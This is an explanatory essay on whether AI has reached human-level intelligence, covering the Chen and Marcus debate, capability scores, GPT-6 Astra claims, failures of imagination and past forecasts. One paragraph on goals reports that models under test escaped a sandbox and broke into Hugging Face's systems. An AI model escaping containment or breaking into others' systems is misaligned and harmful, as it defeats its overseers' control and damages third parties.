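In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California, San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, using a definition of general intelligence very close to the usual one for AGI. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, because intelligence best explains it, and never look inside their heads to check. They think we should judge machines the same way.

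They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for their university:

| Tier | What it takes | Do language models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
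| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few humans meet it |

A result for the lowest tier came in March 2025, when other researchers at the same university ran a Turing test with OpenAI's model GPT-4.5. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and had to say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its trials. The researchers had told the model to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture. Without that instruction, judges chose it only 36 per cent of the time. So the test mainly shows that the model can play a part very well for five minutes.

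Chen and colleagues also respond to several common objections:

- **It has no body.** They reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it only ever spoke to us by radio. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- **It has no goals of its own.** They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers but only when someone asks. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility and not for intelligence.
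- **It hallucinates, stating falsehoods with confidence.** So do people, who have false memories and biases and are often sure of them.
- **It needs far more data than a child.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year.

Philosophers on Daily Nous found some of these replies too hasty. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it a human-centred bias to expect a machine to do the human tasks that involve a body. The radio alien might well be intelligent, but that doesn't mean it could do almost everything a person can.

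The reply about goals has partly held up. Models still mostly start work when someone gives them a task, but they now choose their own means, sometimes alarmingly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those models showed more initiative than an oracle does, even if people had set the original task.

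On hallucination, another commenter says that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they are shaky on, whereas a model's mistakes are harder to predict. If that's true, the main difference is how predictable the errors are, not how many there are. A person who knows when to say "I'm not sure" is more useful than one who makes the same number of mistakes but sounds equally confident about everything.

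The chess example also leaves out the ability to learn. Of two equally strong masters, the one who took a year to reach that level is probably better at learning, which is itself a cognitive task that people do. The conclusion as a whole has a similar problem. Nearly every healthy person can remember tomorrow what they learned today, and language models have been bad at this. It's hard to say that a system can do almost all human cognitive tasks if it lacks an ability that so many of those tasks rely on.

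### Benchmarks and pigeons

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, expands on a reply they published in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with high scores on tests.

They point out that tests are easy to game. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human, largely by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy whose odd English and gaps in knowledge seemed natural. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody infers that the pigeons could reason about people. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so a machine that matches a person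 on one task may not match them on the next.

This objection has force because the difference in process can affect performance. Some medical models still answer correctly after researchers remove information that the question depends on, but become unstable when the question changes slightly. In another study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

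In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher of law Brian Leiter similarly notes that law professors have found language models decide cases more like students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written judgments, which often leave out the judges' real reasons.

Their economic evidence is less persuasive. Marcus and his co-authors cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is a forecast, and firms can be slow to use a capable technology. They also play down AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems, arguing that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. The mathematical results that followed in 2026 included solutions to famous problems that experts had worked hard on, which weakens this argument considerably,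 though their complaint about reliability has held up better.

### Does it matter where the machine came from?

Maudlin's main objection is that we should judge a performance in light of what else we know about the performer. When we see a person solve a hard problem, we also know that they have a human brain and aren't secretly looking up the answer on a phone. Similarly, he says, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if you know that somebody has been filling the shops with imitation apples. We know that engineers built language models by training them on human writing, and he thinks taking this into account is ordinary good reasoning, not bias. When another commenter asked whether a machine's performance could ever be good enough to count by itself, he said no.

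He is right that a system's origin is relevant. If a model learned from a website that contains the exam and its answers, its high mark is weak evidence of ability. But origin is relevant to ability mainly because it helps us predict where the system will fail, and we can check those predictions. Once a model has solved problems that nobody had solved before, we can't explain that success by saying that someone had already written down the answer.

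In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) takes the point about origins further. He argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because we don't fully know how human minds work but do know that language models work by predicting tokens. In his view, token prediction explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish that a machine had AGI, he would want evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does.

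No machine could meet that standard, because every machine's mechanism explains what it does. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything we say in terms of neurons, yet the standard implies otherwise. "It predicts tokens" describes what the training rewards, not what the network learned to do in order to predict them well. Leon Bergen, one of the people Vannacci is answering, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

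### Fool's gold and stage magic

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, argues in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that defining intelligence by "cognitive tasks" is circular if a cognitive task just means one that requires intelligence. He also argues that the definition is too broad, because it covers both intelligence and a good imitation of it, so it can't be used to tell which one a machine has. Similarly, if you define gold as a yellow metal, you can't use that definition to rule out pyrite, or fool's gold.

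Feser holds that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning from one proposition to another. He follows Searle in saying that a computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, not to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. However convincing the tricks become, we know they aren't real magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

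The comparison works better for some things that minds do than for others. A magician who seems to saw a woman in half hasn't done it, and a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a calculator that adds 5 and 7 does get 12, and a valid proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. A perfect imitation of intelligence is therefore intelligent if intelligence means the ability to get such things right, but it might not be if intelligence means understanding what they mean. Feser is interested in the second sense, and his argument is much the same as Searle's.

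Chemists can tell gold from pyrite with tests that both the miner and the buyer accept, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a system grasps a meaning that goes beyond testing what the system can do with it.

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher of science, doubts that the question has a single answer. In *Turing cycles* he writes that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a machine may be intelligent in one sense but not in another. He also complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and robots from films.

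Psychologists do have a technical notion of general intelligence, called *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and *g* is the statistical factor behind this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to that work. But *g* describes how abilities go together in people. A person who can do university mathematics can almost always remember a short story the next day. In machines, one ability is a much poorer guide to another, which supports Magnus's view.

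### Scoring the abilities separately

One way to deal with a grab bag is to go through it item by item. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in October 2025, when they gave two OpenAI models up to 10 points for each of their ten abilities:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
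| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The definition's website lists only these two models, so the scores cover systems from 2023 and 2025, not those of late 2026. The total score more than doubled in about two years, but the score for storing memories did not improve.

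In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory would collect nine points towards AGI, although it would forget everything between sessions. In principle, a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have this defect. The result also depends heavily on the kind of average used. GPT-5 would score zero under the geometric mean, another standard average, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

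After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. Hardly anyone would say he had lost his general intelligence, although he couldn't have learned a new profession. Whether a system that scores zero for memory can have "general intelligence" depends partly on how we use the phrase, but the lack of memory limits what the system can do under any definition.

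### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived. He had said much the same months earlier (Kahn, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, 2026).

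Huang has a lot to gain from the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account didn't use the word "AGI" when the company launched the model. Huang's statement isn't independent evidence, though he could still be right.

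Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a consultancy, then agreed with Huang, using its own definition of AGI, published in August 2025. The lowest level in that definition requires a system to learn, collaborate and build tools within a particular field and under close supervision. The usual definition requires far more, that a system can do almost everything a person can do, so Forrester can be right by its own definition even if Huang is wrong by the usual one.

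AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, assessed Astra against tests that people had proposed before it existed. They found no generally accepted test for AGI, and the evidence for Astra was very uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on operating a computer and 57.9 per cent on a test of command-line work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it.

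Some of the older proposals are much more practical. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wanted it to be able to do the jobs people do for a living. Others are very demanding. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of AGI. The ten include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Most people could do neither, so a machine might fail both and still match an ordinary person.

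It is also unclear which machine the claim is about. AGI Society points out that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra's job was to formalise and check it. If one system is best at mathematics and another is best at office work, it doesn't follow that either has general intelligence. A reader of Leiter Reports raises a more basic problem by asking whether the supposedly intelligent thing is GPT-5, one conversation with it or the whole mass of computation. For questions about ability, Burnell and colleagues' advice to test a whole system, including its tools, avoids this problem.

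### Taking away the word

In 2011 Chalmers proposed a way to find out whether a dispute is about facts or only about words. You ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. If they can't find a sentence without the word that one accepts and the other rejects, they were arguing about the word. Here is what happens if we ban "intelligent", "AGI" and their relatives:

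| Who disagrees | What they still disagree about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Marcus | Little that anyone can identify, until Huang says what he thinks Astra can do | A list of tasks |
| Forrester and those with a higher bar | Possibly nothing, since both can accept the same test results | A decision about how to use the word |
| Chen and colleagues, and Marcus and his co-authors | How well models cope with new situations, and whether they know when they might be wrong | Tests on unfamiliar tasks that also record the model's confidence |
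| Chen and colleagues, and Maudlin | How similar a model's way of reaching answers is to a person's | Research on what happens inside brains and networks |
| Searle's supporters and his critics | Whether the machine grasps any meaning, or only handles symbols | No agreed test |

Most of these disputes are partly about facts and partly about definitions. Even if Chen and Marcus agreed on every test result, they might still disagree about how reliable a system has to be before its intelligence counts as general, and no further experiment would resolve that. But in 2026 they also disagreed widely about the facts, particularly about how far good performance in tests carries over to ordinary work.

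Maudlin's disagreement is mixed as well. Scientists could discover whether a network solves a problem in much the same way as a person. If its method turned out to be very different, Maudlin would take that as evidence against intelligence, while Chen and colleagues say intelligence doesn't have to follow the human model.

The argument about understanding is about more than the word "understand". Searle's supporters and critics could agree on everything the room does and how it does it, and stop using the word, but still disagree about whether the questions and answers mean anything to the system itself. That may be a question about consciousness, which Searle explicitly targeted in later versions of his argument. The answer matters a great deal for whether we could have moral obligations to a machine, but an employer doesn't need it to judge whether the machine can do a job.

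## When is a claim about AI a failure of imagination?

Each side in the argument over human-level AI accuses the other of a failure of imagination. Proponents think sceptics call human-level AI impossible only because they can't picture how it would work, while sceptics think proponents call it achievable only because they can't picture how much it would take. Both accusations are sometimes right, but they are easy to make and often replace an argument.

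### Judging all machines by a few

Turing accused sceptics of a failure of imagination in 1950, though he didn't use the phrase. He listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. They usually gave no reason. Turing suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly, did one narrow job and were useless for a slightly different one. He compared this to the way English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

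Turing also explained why the machines people had seen were a misleading sample. Most had hardly any memory, and a machine with little memory can't behave in many different ways. Their lack of variety was therefore due to a lack of storage, which engineers were already increasing. Turing's charge of failed imagination is better than most because he identified what the familiar machines had in common and gave a reason to expect it to change.

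His explanation covers only the abilities on the list, such as using words properly, which machines can now do. It doesn't cover experiences such as enjoying strawberries and cream, because no amount of storage would settle whether a machine has them. Turing noted that objections of this sort were often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

Turing was gentler with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He thought this was a fair reading of the evidence she had, and noted that it didn't commit her to saying no machine could ever originate anything. She may still have been wrong about the engine itself, because it was a universal computer and so could in principle originate anything a modern computer can.

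A later version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He blamed the objection on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Learning the rules of chess doesn't make anyone a grandmaster, and a programmer can know every line of a program without knowing what it will produce.

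### Clarke's two errors

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke did much to popularize the phrase "failure of imagination." In *Hazards of Prophecy*, Clarke (1962) collected confident statements that some invention was impossible and sorted the mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the relevant facts are known, but the expert doesn't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

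Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who wrote at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry a person a long way through the air. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make it possible. The Wright brothers needed only a petrol engine and wings, and the basic facts of aerodynamics were already in print.

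Professor A. W. Bickerton made a more instructive mistake in 1926, when he argued that nobody could send a projectile to the Moon. To escape the Earth, it would have to travel at 7 miles a second, which gives each gram about 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories a gram, so Bickerton concluded that the explosive couldn't even carry itself away from the Earth, let alone a load. His arithmetic was correct, but the fuel doesn't have to leave the Earth. A rocket can burn many grams of fuel fairly close to the ground for each gram that escapes.

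In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for each pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the real figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he assumed an extravagant route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would waste most of its fuel. The argument from the Ingenia theorem went wrong in much the same way. Its mathematics was sound, but it moved without justification from arbitrary patterns of behaviour to human behaviour.

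Clarke illustrates failures of imagination with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical composition. Nobody could fetch a piece of a star, but each element absorbs and gives off light of particular colours. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify elements from a distance by splitting up their light.

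The physicist Ernest Rutherford similarly mocked the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. In the experiments he knew, starting a nuclear reaction took more energy than people could get back. He hadn't allowed for a reaction that keeps itself going, as a fire does. Uranium fission turned out to work this way, and scientists in Chicago started the first chain reaction five years after he died.

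Someone could have corrected Newcomb or Campbell by showing them the published work, but in 1835 there was no such work to show Comte. Arguments from the lack of a known method, such as Landgrebe and Smith's, risk repeating Comte's mistake.

Clarke drew a famous law from his examples: if a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and if he says it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". The first half has no deadline, so almost nothing could refute it. Clarke did give dates for his own optimistic predictions. In a talk around 1970, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. He also thought that within a few decades people could breed an animal, perhaps from chimpanzees, with ten times the intelligence, to relieve the shortage of servants.

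### Proof, or lack of imagination?

In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett said that philosophers tend to mistake a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. They try to picture something, fail, and conclude that it couldn't exist.

Dennett had already applied the idea to AI in 1988, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. His main historical example is René Descartes, who predicted in 1637 that a machine might utter words when someone touched it but could never reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Descartes knew the clockwork figures of his day. Dennett suggests that he could see that even ten thousand gears would never hold a conversation, but that a million gears turning millions of times a second would have seemed to him too silly to consider, though not contradictory. Language models have since refuted his prediction about machines,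 although he was right about clockwork.

Dennett thinks objections that should rest on logic often rest on distaste. At a debate in 1978, Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor attacked Roger Schank's programs for understanding language as mistaken in principle. By the end, according to Dennett, Chomsky had conceded that the mind might be a collection of hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices, as Schank thought, but said this would be a shame because psychology would not be interesting. Wanting psychology to be interesting is not evidence that Schank was wrong.

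Dennett mainly argued against Hilary Putnam, who doubted that anyone could program a machine with all of a sensible person's background knowledge. Putnam said it would take generations of researchers, if it was possible at all. Dennett replied that Douglas Lenat was already trying with CYC, a project in which people typed in millions of facts by hand, and that the only way to find out was to wait for the result.

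Putnam turned out to be largely right about CYC. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023, and it never acquired anything like a person's common sense. But language models picked up much of that knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules. Putnam's doubts would have been a failure of imagination only if he had extended them from hand-written rules to every method.

Dennett accepts that some impossibility claims are proofs, but these can be hard to tell from failures of imagination. He contrasts the philosopher's solution, which is more argument, with the AI researcher's, which is to "Build it and see." A machine that works refutes the claim that it was impossible, but one that fails shows only that this particular machine doesn't work.

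One of his own comparisons suggests something better. He says philosophers treat AI researchers like people who keep trying to square the circle, which means using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. A circle of radius 1 has area $\pi$, so the square needs sides of length $\sqrt{\pi}$. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can produce only lengths you can get from 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that $\pi$ is not a solution of any such equation, so $\sqrt{\pi}$ isn't either.

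A geometrical proof of impossibility rules out every possible construction, including those nobody has thought of. Dennett complains that philosophers' arguments against AI depend instead on assumptions about what is plausible. The argument from Gödel's theorem comes closest to such a proof, but as Lucas conceded, it also needs a philosophical premise.

### What proponents fail to picture

Hubert Dreyfus was accused of a failure of imagination and accused others of the same. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people. Dreyfus, in turn, accused AI researchers of what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy. He said they assumed that their early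 programs were on a path to human-level AI, so they counted any improvement as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

It's a good joke, but some first steps really do lead to the Moon. In the same year that Bickerton proved the trip impossible, Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. Plenty of monkeys have climbed higher. Goddard's rocket was nevertheless a first step, because there was a formula, published by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in 1903, that connected it to the journey:

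$$\Delta v=v_e\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

- $\Delta v$ is the speed that the rocket gains.
- $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust.
- $m_0$ is its mass at launch, and $m_1$ is its mass once the fuel has gone.

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second needs about 42 tons at launch for every ton that reaches escape speed, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. That is a lot of fuel, but the same principle works all the way up, whereas climbing a tree can take you no higher than its top.

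A rising test score doesn't show how much further an AI method can go. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists several systems that people hailed as first steps toward general AI, including the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods led mainly to better chess. GPT-3's successors share its basic design of a large network that learns to predict text, and by 2026 they were proving theorems. People had described both systems in much the same way, so nobody could have used those descriptions to predict which approach would go further.

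Mitchell lists the first-step fallacy among four fallacies that explain why AI researchers have so often been overconfident. Another is the belief that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Mitchell explains this mistake by quoting Marvin Minsky: "we're least aware of what our minds do best." In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. But a second is long enough to see that a stranger on the kerb is about to step into the road, which takes a great deal of knowledge about people and traffic.

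The charge against proponents is strongest here, because people can't allow for work they don't notice themselves doing. It is especially damaging to AI that relies on people to write down what they know, and less so to machines that have plenty of examples to learn from. Of the technologies that Mitchell listed in 2021 as harder than expected, conversational machines are now widespread, while household robots lag behind.

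Mitchell's third fallacy is to trust the names researchers give to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. When machines outscored people on question sets with "reading comprehension" in the title, headlines said computers were becoming better readers than humans. But some programs had learned shortcuts, such as a statistical link between certain words and the right answer, that wouldn't help them read anything else.

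The remaining fallacy, in her view, is to think that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body or emotions. This is more of an open dispute than a fallacy, and language models have gone much further without bodies than her account suggests. All four points are mainly about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Someone could avoid all four fallacies and still think human-level AI is possible.

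Dennett (1994) makes a similar complaint about his own side, although he is discussing consciousness, not ability. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, he says that roboticists who claimed they could in principle build a conscious robot by hand were guilty of "hubristic overstatement". He compares them to an animator who claims his studio could draw *Schindler's List* so realistically that nobody would know it was a cartoon. No law of nature forbids this, since each frame is only a pattern of grey dots, but anyone who claims it casually has little idea how much the film contains.

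### Does picturing something show that it is possible?

Both versions of the charge assume some connection between what people can imagine and what is possible. In ordinary life this connection seems reliable enough. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* describes a philosopher who judges that she could have been a musician. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* summarises a general rule that the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993: you are justified in judging that something is possible if you can imagine a world that you take to make it true.

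Peter van Inwagen thinks this rule is much harder to satisfy than it looks. His example is transparent iron. Most people would say they can imagine it, but they picture a clear, solid object labeled "iron". To imagine transparent iron itself, they would have to picture how iron atoms could be arranged so that light passes through, and hardly anyone can. Van Inwagen concludes that we don't know whether such far-fetched things are possible.

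Van Inwagen accepts several other ways of knowing what is possible or impossible, which *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists. Some impossibilities are obvious, such as a bottle made of liquid wine. We can know others through mathematics and logic. Facts about how the world is put together make it reasonable to believe that no moon could be made of cheese. We also know that anything that actually exists is possible.

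*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that van Inwagen's argument would undermine everyday judgements too, since the philosopher can't describe her life as a musician in full detail either. In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri raise two problems for Yablo's rule, which van Inwagen takes for granted when he argues that we can't satisfy it. If they are right, his argument loses its support, but people also can't rely on the rule to show that something they have imagined is possible.

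These philosophers are mostly discussing whether something is possible in the broadest sense, even under different laws of nature. People who argue about AI usually want to know what physics and engineering allow, and imagination is a much worse guide to that. Before 1882, an amateur could easily picture himself unveiling a squared circle, because he didn't have to picture the steps of the construction, which were the impossible part, just as a film about an android doesn't have to show its program.

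The argument for human-level AI that starts from the brain begins with van Inwagen's safest rule, that whatever is actual is possible, so it doesn't depend on imagining anything. But no example of superintelligence exists, so a proponent has to say how people or machines would produce it.

Sceptics have strong evidence that something is impossible only when they can show that it couldn't happen. Lindemann did this when he proved that nobody could square the circle. Comte just couldn't see how anyone would analyse a star, which isn't strong evidence that it was impossible.

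### The impossible things that stayed impossible

Clarke chose the experts on his list because they were wrong. Suppose scientists declare 1,000 ideas impossible and are mistaken about 20 of them. An accurate book about those 20 could still give readers the impression that scientists are nearly always wrong about such things, when their error rate is 2 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, and we can't estimate it from Clarke's examples.

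Many claims that something is impossible have held up. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle, trisecting an angle, doubling a cube or building a perpetual motion machine. It was right about all four, though no one had yet proved the three geometrical constructions impossible. So a sceptic who can't give a principle that rules something out may still be correct, and the charge of a failure of imagination can show only that the claim lacks support.

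Clarke mentions perpetual motion once, in an aside, as a wild dream quite unlike the electric light. He is right that they differ, but calling one "wild" doesn't explain why. Inventors have long drawn wheels with weights on hinged arms, which swing outwards on the way down and so seem to push harder than the weights coming up on the other side. But in a full turn each weight rises exactly as far as it falls, so gravity adds no net energy, and friction gradually stops the wheel. The conservation of energy rules out every other design too, so a critic doesn't need to find the flaw in each new machine or wonder whether a cleverer inventor will come along.

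Other claims have held only for the method people had in mind. Chemists said nobody could turn lead into gold, and no chemical reaction can. But physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have done it in tiny amounts by knocking three protons out of lead nuclei.

More basically, accusing someone of a failure of imagination describes the person and doesn't refute the argument. Lucas's argument fails because he couldn't establish that his own reasoning is consistent. If his premises had been true, a lack of imagination wouldn't have weakened his argument. Likewise, even if a perpetual motion inventor is right that physicists lack imagination, their objections to his machine still hold.

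### A principle or a mechanism

The charge does have force against a sceptic who says "never" without a principle that rules out every route, and against a proponent who says "we will" without a mechanism that leads from what exists now to the goal. Either can answer by supplying what is missing, and the two sides can then discuss whether the principle is true or the mechanism works.

| Claim | What people offer in support | Does the charge have force? |
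|---|---|---|
| Nobody will square the circle | A proof that covers every construction | No |
| Nobody will learn what stars are made of | No known way to get a sample | Yes. Nothing ruled out learning it from a distance |
| No machine can match a mathematician's mind | Gödel's theorem and a premise about human consistency | No. It has a principle, and critics have to show where it fails |
| Nobody will ever engineer human-level intelligence | No known mathematics can model the brain | Yes, unless a principle rules out new mathematics and routes that need no such model |
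| Better chess programs will lead to general intelligence | Improving results at chess | Yes. Nobody explained how the skill would spread |
| AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people | AI can help to design better AI | Partly. It names a mechanism, but how far that goes is unknown |

The last of these claims is now the most contested. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines. He dismisses self-improvement as an idea that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and that lets them avoid the technical details. This demand for a mechanism is fair when applied to I. J. Good's original argument, which included no evidence that each generation of machines would improve enough on the last.

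*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites an assessment by the research organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. At least part of the mechanism is therefore already operating, though that doesn't show that it will continue to superintelligence.

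Williams defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly, acknowledges what it can plainly do, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. Such a sceptic can still doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change dramatically soon afterwards. Williams is sympathetic to these doubts, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but he admits that he knows of no decisive reason for them. He also thinks the best reasons cast doubt only on the speed and scale of change that enthusiasts expect, not on its direction.

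This kind of sceptic is hard to accuse of a failure of imagination, because they can picture the outcome and are disputing its size and timing. Newport is more open to the charge. He says that if superintelligence is possible at all, it is "many, many key technical innovations away", but he can't count discoveries that nobody has made, and Rutherford's generation turned out to need only a few. To support his estimate, Newport would have to name the missing abilities and explain why research that AI is already speeding up won't supply them soon.

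## How have past predictions about AI turned out?

People have made predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Until recently the best-known wrong predictions were too optimistic, but since about 2022 forecasters have more often underestimated progress. The reasons behind the predictions are worth assessing along with the dates, because people still give many of the same reasons today.

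### A chess champion in ten years

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave an after-dinner talk that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem and to write music that critics would value.

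They had some grounds for confidence. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic, and they thought people solved problems the same way, using rules of thumb to narrow the search. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a history of the field according to which researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intellect.

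Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. It searched about 200 million positions a second and couldn't do much else. The prediction about a theorem is harder to score. It came true about thirty years late if the Robbins problem was important enough to count, and nearly sixty years late if only the results of 2026 count. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the program behind the chess forecast and laughed at the forecast at the time because they knew too much about chess to believe it.

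Herbert Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People usually cite it from his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Robots still can't reliably do a load of laundry, so Simon was at least 41 years too early.

Simon seems to have written that machines would be able to do every job and that people would go on doing some of them. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. But Simon's two predictions are consistent, because people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because this frees up time for surgery.

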